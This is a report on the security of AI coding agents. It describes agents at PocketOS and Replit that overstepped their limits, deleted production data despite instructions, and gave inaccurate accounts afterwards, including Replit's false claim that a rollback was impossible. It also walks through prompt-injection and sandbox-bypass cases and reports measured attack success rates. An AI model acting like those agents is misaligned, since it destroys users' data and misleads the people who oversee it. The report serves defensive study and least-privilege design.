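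Crane, who had relied on written rules himself, reached the same conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Such rules are still worth writing because they probably prevent many mistakes and can express preferences that no permission system covers, but they should not be the only protection a production database has against an agent's mistakes.

### The agent's confession as evidence

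When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Many headlines relied on this reply. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Replit's agent had similarly said it "panicked instead of thinking".

These statements are weak evidence of what caused the deletions. The model writes an explanation as it writes any other answer, by continuing the text in front of it, which by then includes the deletion and an angry user asking for a reason. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what the user seems to want. An apology that lists broken rules fits the conversation whether or not those rules affected the earlier decision. The PocketOS agent even listed the Git rule among its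 violations, although the rule did not cover what it had done.

Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that "the rollback did work". A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account at the time.

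The record of the session is much better evidence than the agent's admission. It can show which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and in what order, and the service's logs can confirm which requests it received. Crane's account of the deletion request is convincing because Railway published the same request.

### How far to trust the accounts

Most of the detail comes from the two customers, but the vendors confirmed the main facts. Railway confirmed the token, the single request and the immediate deletion, even though it had good reason to dispute Crane's account. Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The details of the staging task, the mismatched credential and the token's original purpose come mainly from Crane. He was writing during the outage and had already contacted lawyers, so he had reasons to emphasise the vendors' failures.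 Railway's account is not neutral either, because it promotes the company's own agent and tools as safer ways to connect.

Retellings are less reliable than either. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another machine-written entry, reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. Notebookcheck omits "git" from the rule the agent quoted, which turns a narrow instruction into a general ban that the agent plainly broke. Leib's report calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", but Cursor and Railway are separate companies.

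The cases also don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because people don't post about the thousands of tasks that go normally, and some companies that lose data surely keep quiet about it.

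## The flaw classes and vendors' responses compared

No attacker caused PocketOS's data loss, but anyone who stole the same token could have deleted the same volume. The table therefore lists accidents and attacks together.

| Case | What the attacker controlled | Model involved? | What the user did | Control that failed | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurXecute | A message in a Slack channel | Yes | Asked for a summary | Approval before settings change | None known |
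| Copilot's approval switch | Text in a source file | Yes | Asked for help with the code | Approval before settings change | None known |
| `git.exe` | A file in the project | No | Opened the folder | Workspace Trust, off by default | None known |
| Worktree setup commands | A settings file in the project | No | Started the agent | Trust prompt, which came too late | None known |
| Shell built-ins | Text the agent read | Yes | Asked for ordinary work | Allowlist | None known |
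| DuneSlide | A web page or an MCP server's reply | Yes | Asked for ordinary work | Limit on where the agent could write | None known |
| Git hooks | Text the agent read | Yes | Let the agent work | Sandbox, which left hooks writable | None known |
| Python environments | Text the agent read | Yes | Let the agent work | Sandbox, which did not cover the Python extension | None known |
| GhostApproval | A symbolic link in the project | Yes | Asked for setup help and, in some editors, approved an edit | Approval prompt, which named the wrong file | None known |
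| MCPoison | An MCP entry in a shared project | No | Approved an earlier version | Approval, tied only to a name | None known |
| Altered Claude Code extension | A credential for Cursor's marketplace | No | Received an update | Limits on who could replace an extension | Up to 5,000 users may have received it |
| Altered Cline program | A publishing token | Probably, in obtaining the token | Installed a new version | Separation between the sorting agent and publishing | About 4,000 downloads |
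| PocketOS | Nothing | Yes | Gave the agent a routine task | Limits on the token | Customers lacked data for part of a weekend |
| Replit | Nothing | Yes | Declared a code freeze | The freeze, which was only an instruction | Live data deleted, later restored |

Four of these cases involved no model when the attack ran. In all four cases with known harm, a credential, a login or an automated job had more access than it needed. The other ten were demonstrations, but criminals have used at least one similar route. Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign, known as Contagious Interview, in which a project's task file ran malicious scripts as soon as the developer trusted the workspace.

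### Seven classes of flaw

CurXecute and Copilot's approval switch belong to the writable-permissions class, in which the agent can change the files that set its own limits. The same error can occur without an agent making the change. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) found in *CVE-2026-35603* that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI trusted a Windows folder that any ordinary user could write to. One user could therefore run commands in another user's session, even an administrator's. That attack requires an account on the machine, whereas a stranger attacking through a coding agent may only need to post a message.

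Execution before trust, as with `git.exe` and the worktree commands, is a very old error. Mindgard lists GitPython, Git LFS and two of Git's own graphical tools among the programs that had to fix versions of the `git.exe` flaw, and notes that Git for Windows already skips the current folder when searching for programs. AI editors have added more files that can start a program, such as lists of MCP servers, and each needs the same trust check.

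The allowlist bypasses and Cursor's flaw with case-sensitive file names both come from matching text instead of enforcing a restriction. Web programmers made the same mistake when they tried to stop attacks by searching form input for dangerous words. Attackers used to need a way to submit commands, and a coding agent now gives them one. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes a related flaw in Antigravity, which blocked the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file of secrets when it needed to restrict access to the file itself. The agent turned to a terminal command instead.

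DuneSlide's working-directory flaw let the agent set its own boundary by naming the folder it could write to. An online shop makes the same mistake if it accepts whatever price the customer's browser sends. The mistake is easy to make with a model because a tool call looks like part of the editor's own program, even when an outsider's text determined its contents.

The Git hook and Python flaws involved trusted programs that read the agent's output. Office macros have long caused similar problems. This class of flaw matters more now that sandboxes block more direct attacks.

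Misleading consent covers two old errors. GhostApproval depended on following a symbolic link without showing where it led. MCPoison depended on approving something that could change before use, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. More now depends on the approval, because a person has to judge a long series of actions that a stranger's text may have influenced.

Saltzer and Schroeder addressed the problem of over-broad credentials in 1975. An agent adds the risk that it will look for a credential itself when it can't complete its task, as the agent at PocketOS did.

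Most of the underlying errors are old, which is fairly good news for vendors because programmers already know how to resolve a path, check a signature or restrict a token. The repairs still aren't easy, since an editor needs them in many more places than a typical program does. The new elements are prompt injection and the agent's ability to find another route when one fails.

The classes also overlap, since CurXecute combined writable permissions with an editor that started whatever the file named.

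### Two surveys of the market

Marzouk, who found a way around Microsoft's fix for the approval switch, published a much larger set of findings called IDEsaster in December 2025. According to The Hacker News, he found more than 30 vulnerabilities over six months in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features to steal data or run code. Marzouk said he was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI editor he tested.

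That result suggests a shared design problem, because separate companies are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently in every product. But the coverage describes the products only as popular and doesn't explain how they were chosen, so the result can't be generalized to every editor on the market. Less well-known tools could be better or worse.

Twenty-four of Marzouk's findings had CVEs, but only seven of the 26 in the Black Hat Asia audit did. This suggests that the number of CVEs depends heavily on how researchers and vendors handle the reports.

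In March 2026, Piotr Ryciak of Mindgard presented an audit of coding agents at [un]prompted, a conference for people who work on AI security. Mindgard sorts the findings by how much the attacker and user have to do:

- attacks that need no action from the user beyond opening the project
- attacks that need one click
- attacks that rely on auto-run
- attacks that wait and take effect later

The last group is a useful addition, because a test that ends when the agent finishes its task would miss it.

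The figures usually cited for this audit come from a separate article, Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*. It reports 37 vulnerabilities in more than 15 tools, which Mindgard reduced to 25 recurring patterns. Enyioha helps develop OpenCode, one of the affected tools, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem, although his article also introduces OpenCode's own sandbox. The patterns fall into four categories: running code, prompt injection, stealing data, and trust that persists after the trusted thing has changed. Claude Code had nine variants of the last category.

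Mindgard says it examined the major products, naming Codex, Kiro, Antigravity and Cursor "and others", but does not explain how it chose them. Enyioha adds that every tool on Mindgard's disclosure list had an exploitable flaw, but a list of disclosures would leave out any tool where the researchers found nothing. Mindgard also sells security testing for AI systems. The audit is good evidence that these flaws are common in well-known products, but it does not reliably show what share of all coding agents has them.

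The patterns among the flaws may matter more than the total. According to Enyioha, requiring approval for configuration files would block nine of the 25, and controls on outgoing traffic would close all six routes for stealing data. The two surveys and the Black Hat audit cover many of the same products and probably some of the same flaws, so their totals shouldn't be added.

### How long repairs took

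The next table compares the time from the first report to a fix that users could install.

| Flaw | Time to fix | Vendor's first answer | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worktree setup commands | 3 days | Fixed, then closed as informative | No advisory |
| MCPoison | 13 days | Accepted | CVE |
| CurXecute | 22 days | Accepted | CVE |
| DuneSlide | 6 weeks | Rejected, then reopened | CVEs, 12 weeks after the fix |
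| Copilot's approval switch | About 6 weeks | Accepted | CVE |
| Shell built-ins | About 5 months | Accepted | CVE |
| `git.exe` | About 8 months | Out of scope, then reopened | CVE from VulnCheck, before the fix |

The difficulty of the repair explains only part of the difference. To handle shell built-ins, Cursor had to rethink how it classified commands, so five months is understandable. Calling Git by its full path is a much smaller change, but it took the longest, more likely because Cursor had classed the report as outside its responsibility and then stopped replying.

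Cursor evidently had a working process for reports it accepted. The Hacker News (2026) counted 33 advisories that Cursor had published by mid-July. Cursor published one of them, for the Git hook flaw, three days before Mindgard asked for an update and got no reply. Cursor's security page says it acknowledges reports within five business days, but Mindgard waited a month for a substantive reply.

Vendors also disagreed about how to treat the same flaw. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reported flaws in several coding tools, including some that ran a program planted in the project folder on Windows. According to The Hacker News, GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity, while Google called its report valid but had not released a patch by June 4. OpenAI closed its report as not applicable because an attacker who could replace Git would already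 control the machine. However, the attack does not involve replacing Git, because the planted file arrives with a cloned project. Amazon issued a CVE and a fix for a different flaw in Kiro, which let the agent write a task file that ran automatically.

Ranking the companies by their responses would be a mistake, because the type of report seems to predict the answer better than the vendor does. Most refusals concerned attacks that start with a hostile project or require the user's approval. Anthropic refused the GhostApproval and SymJack reports, but Kalendarov and colleagues singled it out as the most responsible vendor in handling the shared Windows folder flaw. Google fixed GhostApproval in one Antigravity product and declined a similar report on another.

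Published disputes also make refusals look more common than they probably are. Mindgard's *Disclosures* lists 156 reports to 24 vendors, who accepted 132 and have patched 98. The reports cover many kinds of AI products, including Nvidia's software for running models, and the counts are Mindgard's own. Still, the 85% acceptance rate suggests that vendors don't routinely dismiss researchers.

### The case for refusing a report

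The vendors' best argument goes beyond Cursor's appeal to shared responsibility. Vendors can't reasonably promise that models will resist injected instructions, because models can't do so reliably. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, vendors could never fix them all, and customers would struggle to tell a broken control from a bad decision by the model. It makes sense to reserve "vulnerability" for cases where a promised protection fails.

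But many of the refused reports were about exactly that. Cursor's sandbox let DuneSlide write outside the permitted area, and in GhostApproval, Claude Code's approval prompt named one file while Claude Code changed another. In the `git.exe` case, Cursor's own code picked the program to run, so the flaw didn't depend on a model misreading anything. The argument works better for CursorJack, where the prompt showed the real command.

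Mindgard argues that a company may decide which findings its bug bounty will pay for, but customers can't tell from that decision whether they are safe. Mindgard counts nearly 200 Cursor releases during the months when the `git.exe` flaw was open. A vendor could refuse to pay for a report and still, with little effort, fix the flaw and publish an advisory.

Enyioha, who develops such a tool, is more sympathetic. He considers it defensible to treat lasting trust either as a vulnerability or as a trade-off for convenience. But he rejects the expectation that users will check every update to a project for files that might run code. He is right that this is too great a burden, since few developers could list all the files their tools act on.

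Customers may not hear about it when a vendor fixes a flaw it had previously refused to recognise. After the `git.exe` fix, a customer asked on Cursor's forum for an official advisory or changelog entry (*Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*). Cursor confirmed in the thread that the code had changed and pointed to its updated forum post. That helps people who read the forum, but companies that use automated scanners to find outdated software rely on vulnerability databases.

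### Why one flaw gets several scores

The scores for the Git hook flaw, CVE-2026-26268, range from 8.0 to 9.9 because scorers disagreed about the attack's complexity and the privileges it needs. MITRE's entry and its attached data show that GitHub, which registered the CVE, rated the attack as complex and requiring high privileges, while NIST, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, rated both lower.

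Under CVSS 3.1, both assessments give about 6.0 points for harm. GitHub's ratings add 1.3 points for ease of attack, and NIST's add 3.1. The formula multiplies each sum by 1.08 because the attack crosses a security boundary. Calculated from unrounded figures, the totals are 7.94 and 9.89, which round up to 8.0 and 9.9. The original entry gives 8.1 for GitHub's ratings, probably because it was calculated differently.

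Complexity affects this score more than privileges do. Changing only GitHub's complexity rating would raise the score from 8.0 to 9.1, while changing only the privileges rating would raise it to 8.5. A simple attack by a stranger with no privileges on the machine scores 9.6 if it needs some step by the developer, such as cloning the project.

Scorers also disagree about what counts as user interaction. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) describes the `git.exe` attack as working "without any user interaction" once the developer opens the project, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) counts opening the project as interaction in its 8.8 rating. For the Git hook flaw, both GitHub and NIST assumed no interaction, even though the developer has to set the agent to work.

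A CVSS score depends partly on what access the attacker has and what the victim must do. Both are harder to judge with a coding agent, because the agent has the developer's privileges but may follow the attacker's instructions, and an ordinary request from the developer can trigger the attack.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a separate statistical forecast, estimated on October 27, 2026, that the Git hook flaw had a 0.7% chance of being exploited within 30 days. That forecast may miss attacks on individual developers' machines, which are harder to observe than attacks on public servers. A company deciding what to update first would learn more from the separate ratings, and from whether its developers let agents work in unfamiliar projects, than from the difference between 8.0 and 9.9.

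## Least-privilege permissions for a coding agent

Many of the controls in these cases failed because they depended on something the agent could change, such as a settings file, an environment variable or a field in its own tool call. The rules below make the controls depend only on things the agent can't change. They also give the agent fewer permissions, which limits the damage if a control still fails.

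### Permission files that the agent cannot write

As the settings-file flaws showed, an agent's permissions should be set outside the project so that a cloned project can't loosen them. Claude Code follows this rule for its two most permissive modes, which a project's settings file can't turn on. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and bypass mode skips almost all checks. A project can still turn on the other modes, including one that lets the agent edit files without asking the user.

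A project opened in Cursor can influence what the agent is allowed to do. Users can write a file describing in plain English which actions the Auto-review classifier should lean towards allowing or blocking. A project can include its own version of this file, and Cursor merges the two, so a stranger's repository can add a sentence in favour of a risky action. According to Cursor's reference, a project can also replace a user's stricter setting for reading files outside the workspace. Employers on an eligible plan can override both the project's instructions and its file-reading setting, but the documentation describes no such override for individual users.

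A better merging rule would let a project tighten the user's permissions but never loosen them. Cursor already handles blocked websites this way. A site blocked in either the user's or the project's file stays blocked.

Plain-English permissions have the same weakness as Lemkin's code freeze, because a model has to interpret them. Claude Code's classifier also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, it recommends a deny rule, which it says Claude Code itself enforces regardless of what the model has been told.

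### Operating-system limits on files and networks

The allowlist bypasses are the main argument for enforcing limits through the operating system rather than by matching commands. Zed's *Sandboxing* adds that permissions for individual tools are of limited use when the agent tries to run a complicated script.

The limits have to cover both files and the network. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then gain network access.

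OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex that lets a developer set each path to read, write or deny. A narrow entry overrides a broad one, and "deny" applies if two entries name the same path. A developer can make the project writable, keep one settings folder read-only and deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where web applications often keep passwords. A similar list names the websites that commands may reach. If the developer turns on network access without filling in that list, commands can generally reach the whole internet.

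A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic notes that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If a developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the agent's file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate rule blocks that too. Running the whole agent program inside a single sandbox is more reliable.

The sandbox should also fail safely. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Users can set it to exit instead. The agent can also retry a failed sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and if an allow rule matches the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off.

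### Boundaries taken from real locations

DuneSlide showed why the editor must determine the boundary itself rather than take it from the model's tool call. Before the command starts, the editor should give the operating system the real location of the folder the user opened.

Protected locations inside the boundary need the same care. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes a project's `.git` folder read-only. If `.git` is a file that points to another location, Codex protects that location too. Cohen found that Cursor's sandbox had missed this case.

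### Files written by the agent

A hook, task file or build script that the agent wrote deserves as much suspicion as one from a stranger, because a stranger's text may have determined its contents.

Claude Code protects certain files mostly by restricting writes to them. The protected paths include Git's folder, editor settings, shell startup files and the settings of several build tools. Users can't approve changes to these paths in advance with an allow rule in a settings file. But in auto mode, a separate classifier model approves or blocks each change, so the protection depends on that model's accuracy.

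Review works best at the point where files leave the agent's working area, since everything has to pass through it. OWASP recommends checks that flag changes to rule files, package scripts and build-server instructions, and a named reviewer for sensitive files. Build-server instructions need particular care because an agent with no secrets can write a step that the build server later runs with deployment keys.

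### Approvals for exact content

An approval should cover only the exact content that was reviewed, whether a user or software gives it. If another program changes an action after Claude Code's classifier has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the altered action.

Network access can be limited just as narrowly. When Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode are both on, the agent names the websites a command needs. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those sites. A different command triggered later by an injected instruction can't use the approval to send data, although the approved command might still misuse it.

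Codex always requires approval before calling an MCP tool that its server labels as destructive. This helps with honest servers, but a malicious one can leave the label out. The editor or the company therefore has to decide which tools are dangerous without relying on the server's label.

### Credentials and irreversible actions

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. An agent's credential therefore needs limits on what it can do, where it works and how long it lasts. Expiry is the easiest limit to add and helps against theft, but it does little against a quick mistake. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so even a five-minute token would have given it enough time.

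Some tasks need a secret only at the start. Codex's cloud service, for example, has a setup phase that can use secrets and the network to install what the project needs. The service removes the secrets before the agent starts, so an injected instruction cannot make the agent leak them. The agent then works offline unless the user allows network access.

If the agent needs a credential throughout its task, a proxy outside its environment can hold the credential and add it to the agent's requests. Docker does this for Cursor's own login when Cursor runs in a Docker sandbox. The agent can't copy the credential, but it can still send requests that use it. A proxy for a cloud account would therefore need to check each request, or hold a credential that permits only a few harmless requests.

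The service that holds the data should have final control over irreversible actions, because checks on the developer's side can miss a request. Claude Code looks for commands that would delete the home folder or the whole disk, but Anthropic warns that it may not recognise all of them. These checks would also have missed the PocketOS deletion, which was a request to Railway rather than a local command. A delay like Railway's suits deletions, but it would often defeat the purpose of making a payment or publishing software, so those actions need confirmation beforehand through a phone or security key that the agent can't use.

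### A separate place to work

A separate user account is the simplest way to keep an agent away from the developer's files, because the operating system already stops one user from reading another's private folders. A container goes further by giving the agent its own set of files, and a virtual machine also gives it its own operating system.

A container or virtual machine protects only what the developer leaves outside it. A container with access to the developer's home folder or to Docker's background service offers little protection. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without using Codex's own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. Anthropic describes running the command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, so an attacker would have to get past both.

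The agent should also have its own copy of the project. If the developer's editor opens the same folder from outside the container, it may run the hooks and Python programs that the agent wrote there, which would make the attacks described in the sandbox section possible again.

### The Rule of Two

The rules so far are the same whatever the agent has read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes that into account. It says that, until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

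- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An attack that steals data needs all three. The attacker's text reaches the agent through A, and the agent then finds valuable data through B and sends it away through C. If a task needs all three, Meta says a person must supervise the agent or another reliable check must be in place.

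A coding agent on a developer's machine can normally read untrusted text such as strangers' bug reports, open sensitive data such as SSH keys, and run commands. Meta's example of a coding agent can change production systems inside a company, but a filter lets it read only material from trusted authors. That restriction is hard to copy for open-source work, where most useful bug reports come from strangers. Removing access to sensitive data is usually easier, because fixing a bug rarely requires real customer data or deployment keys.

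An agent can also change its combination during a session. In Meta's example, it first uses the internet without access to private systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens them. Turning off the network isn't enough to make a coding agent give up C, because the agent can still write a secret into a source file that someone publishes later, or write a hook that runs outside the sandbox. It would also have to lose the ability to make those writes, or have a person check them.

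The rule does little to prevent accidents. Nobody had given the PocketOS agent hostile text, so a version of it limited to trusted input could have followed the rule and still deleted the database. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

### Design patterns that keep untrusted text away from decisions

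Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar idea. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six ways to build an agent accordingly:

- **Action selector:** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. It could start one of three approved test suites this way.
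- **Plan then execute:** The model chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A hostile file can affect what goes into a later call but can't add a new one.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as whether a bug report concerns the login page. Another step combines the answers.
- **Dual model:** One model has tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools. The first can pass the second's results to a tool without seeing them.
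- **Code then execute:** The model writes a program for the whole task, and ordinary software runs it.
- **Context minimisation:** The software removes text from the model's input when later steps no longer need it.

Unlike an instruction to ignore suspicious text, these patterns limit what the agent can do, so they still work if the model follows the injection. The safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a software engineering agent would show it only a strictly formatted list of the functions in someone else's code. The agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on to use unfamiliar code.

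### CaMeL and a small example

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, develops the fifth pattern. Suppose a developer asks an agent to run the login test and email the log to the maintainer named in the project's contact file. A model that has seen only this request writes a short program:

1. Read the contact file.
2. Ask a second model, which has no tools, to find the maintainer's address in it.
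3. Run the login test and keep the log.
4. Send the log to the address.

CaMeL then runs the program with its own interpreter, which is ordinary software. An injected instruction in the contact file can't add a fifth step, such as uploading the developer's keys, because the program is already fixed. But it can still make the second model return the attacker's address.

CaMeL handles this by labeling every value with where it came from and who may see it. Here the address comes from a file that outsiders can edit, and the log comes from a private project. The dual-model pattern alone would email the log to that address, but CaMeL's interpreter checks the labels against a policy before step 4. If the policy allows private logs to go only to addresses the developer supplied, CaMeL blocks the email or requires the developer's approval first.

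Someone has to write those policies, and a policy that is too loose would let the email through. A fixed program is also poorly suited to debugging. When a test fails, a developer reads the error to decide what to look at next, but CaMeL keeps that text away from the model that plans the steps. CaMeL could safely send a log or update a ticket, but it would struggle to find an unfamiliar bug.

For most bug fixes, a cruder separation is more practical. One session, with no access to secrets, reads the stranger's report and works on the code. A person then decides what to do with the result. Passing it to a second agent with more permissions would be risky because the result may contain an injected instruction. OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input to the next.

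### A policy for fixing one bug

Suppose a customer reports on GitHub that a web shop's login page rejects passwords containing a plus sign. The developer wants an agent to find the bug, fix it and add a test. The policy for this task could be:

1. The agent works in a container with its own copy of the project. It can't reach the developer's home folder, Docker or other programs on the developer's machine. The developer deletes the container afterwards.
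2. The agent may read the project except for files that hold secrets. It may change source code and tests, but not settings, rule files, Git's folder, build files or build-server instructions.
3. Commands may download software libraries from the company's own server, which accepts no uploads. They can't reach any other address.
4. The agent gets one login, for a test database of invented customers. The login stops working when the task ends.
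5. MCP servers and agent hooks configured in the project don't start.
6. Commands within these limits run without approval. If the fix needs a new library, the developer sees its name, exact version and the change to the build file, and approves only that.
7. The developer reads the agent's changes before applying them to the real project. The agent can't merge or deploy anything.

The operating system and the container enforce the first three rules, the database enforces the fourth, and the program that starts the agent enforces the fifth and sixth. The last holds because the agent has no credential for the real project. None of the rules relies on the model to enforce it. The agent reads a stranger's report and can run commands, so under the Rule of Two it must not have access to anything sensitive. The third rule restricts the network so strictly because the source code may itself be private.

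OpenAI follows a similar principle when it uses Codex internally. It lets low-risk actions proceed within fixed limits and stops riskier ones for review. It also logs what the agent does, which would be a sensible addition here.

### What the policy would have changed

The table applies this policy to the 14 cases compared in the previous section. The results are untested judgements based on how each case worked.

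| Case | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CurXecute | Stopped | The agent can't change the list of MCP servers |
| Copilot's approval switch | Stopped | The agent can't change its settings |
| DuneSlide | Stopped | The agent can't choose its own boundary or reach the developer's editor |
| GhostApproval | Stopped | The developer's SSH and shell files aren't in the container |
| MCPoison | Stopped | The project's MCP servers don't start |
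| PocketOS | Stopped | The agent has no Railway token and can't reach Railway |
| Replit | Stopped | The agent can log in only to a test database |
| Shell built-ins | Limited | The attacker's command could run, but only in the container |
| Git hooks | Limited | A hook that came with the project could run, but only in the container |
| Python environments | Limited | A replaced program could run, but only in the container |
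| Worktree setup commands | Limited | The commands could run, but only in the container |
| `git.exe` | Not affected | The developer's own editor ran the file |
| Altered Claude Code extension | Not affected | The developer's own editor installed the update |
| Altered Cline program | Not affected | Users installed it on their own machines |

The three unaffected cases involve software on the developer's own machine, which a policy for the agent doesn't cover. To limit the harm from the `git.exe` flaw, a developer could also open unfamiliar projects only in a container or virtual machine. Dealing with the altered extension and the Cline program requires controls on publishing and updates.

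When the agent's permissions are limited, the attacker can still run a program. It could read the source code, ruin the agent's copy of the project or change the fix. But it would have no password worth stealing and no server to send the code to. Without real passwords in the session, its records also won't contain a working key if a supplier later loses them, as Fireworks did with Cursor's.

The policy also can't stop an injected instruction from making the agent write bad code. The agent has to change the login page, so it could add a flaw that lets an attacker log in without a password. Only the developer's review or an independent test could catch that before the shop uses the code.

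### How current defaults compare

The four best-known products leave different parts of such a policy to the user. The table shows their defaults on a developer's own machine in late 2026, except for Codex, whose entry dates from June.

| Product | Where commands can write | Network access for commands | Who reviews exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The workspace and temporary folders | None | The user |
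| Cursor | The workspace and temporary folders, if the command can run in the sandbox | A built-in list of sites | A classifier, then the user if the agent persists |
| Claude Code | Anywhere the developer can | No limit from the operating system | A classifier |
| VS Code | Anywhere the developer can, unless the user turns on the sandbox | No limit from the operating system | The user |

Codex comes closest to the policy. It keeps its own settings and Git's folder read-only, and it recommends read-only access in folders without version control, where a bad change is harder to undo. Its web search normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant text, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

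Cursor has protections that require approval before the agent deletes files or changes anything outside the workspace, even if the command would otherwise run automatically.

Claude Code relies most heavily on a model's judgement. Its sandbox is off by default and isn't available when Claude Code runs directly on Windows. Recent versions start in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to approve commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies this change with tests in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Claude Code sensibly removes the contents of files and web pages from the classifier's input, so injected instructions there can't reach it directly. But if the classifier wrongly approves a command, that command runs with all the developer's permissions.

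Codex can also use a model as its reviewer, which OpenAI describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The model reviews only actions that need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, and everything else stays within the existing limits. This is a safer use of a classifier because most commands don't depend on its judgement.

OWASP's guidance is stricter than any of these defaults. It recommends running agents in containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces, and blocking network access when a task doesn't need it. It also recommends replacing the developer's long-lived credentials with temporary ones for the task, and advises against automatic approval in unfamiliar projects. Codex's defaults follow the network advice, but none of the four products gives a local agent its own credentials by default. An editor would struggle to do this alone because the cloud provider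 or database has to issue the credentials.

A developer can get much closer to the policy with existing settings. In Cursor, that means choosing the Workspace read mode and limiting the network to sites in `sandbox.json`. In Claude Code, it means turning on the sandbox in strict mode, making the program exit if the sandbox can't start, and blocking reads outside the project. Codex users can add a profile that denies access to files with secrets. VS Code users need to turn on the sandbox and restrict outgoing traffic separately. With any of these tools, using a container that holds no real credentials protects against mistakes in the settings.

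## What stricter permissions cost and how well they work

The policy for fixing one bug assumes that the model will sometimes follow an injected instruction. If that almost never happened, many developers would reasonably decide that containers and temporary logins weren't worth the trouble. Measured attack success rates range from 84% for Cursor in 2025 to zero for some models in 2026, but the tests were very different.

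### 314 attacks on Cursor and Copilot

For *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 314 malicious instructions and placed them in rule files like those developers download to guide their agents. The attacks covered 70 techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account, from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each attack, the researchers opened the rule file with a small open-source project, asked the agent to refactor the code, and recorded the commands it ran within three minutes.

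Both editors ran with automatic approval on and no commands forbidden, so the results show how often the agent obeyed the attacker when no other control could stop it. The table gives the rates for one TypeScript project.

| Editor and model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Cursor, choosing the model automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
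| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

In Cursor's automatic mode, the rate across five projects ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. Gemini followed far more of the attacks in Cursor than in Copilot, so the editor's instructions and tools seem to matter as well as the model.

Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful even if the agent ran only part of the intended command. In a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the successes had completed the malicious action, so the rates for completed attacks would be about a tenth lower. In a test with 20 of the attacks, changing the text around the malicious instruction cut the successes from 15 to none. The main attacks used plain, undisguised language, and a determined attacker might do better.

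Blocking terminal commands would not have been enough. In another test, the rule file told the agent to put the malicious command into the project's source code, and the agent did so in 277 of 314 attempts. A developer who later ran the program would also run the attacker's command.

### Rates for 2026 models

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test Claude Code and Codex in July. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

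| Product and models | With a model reviewing actions | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic published this comparison with its main competitor, and the results may not be a reliable ranking. Some tasks took place in a web browser, where Trajectory Labs used its own connection, without the protections that each company builds into its browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic reviewer by the time the results appeared.

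The rates are still far below those of 2025, even though Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks and Liu and colleagues did not. But Trajectory Labs optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who optimises against the model the victim uses might succeed more often.

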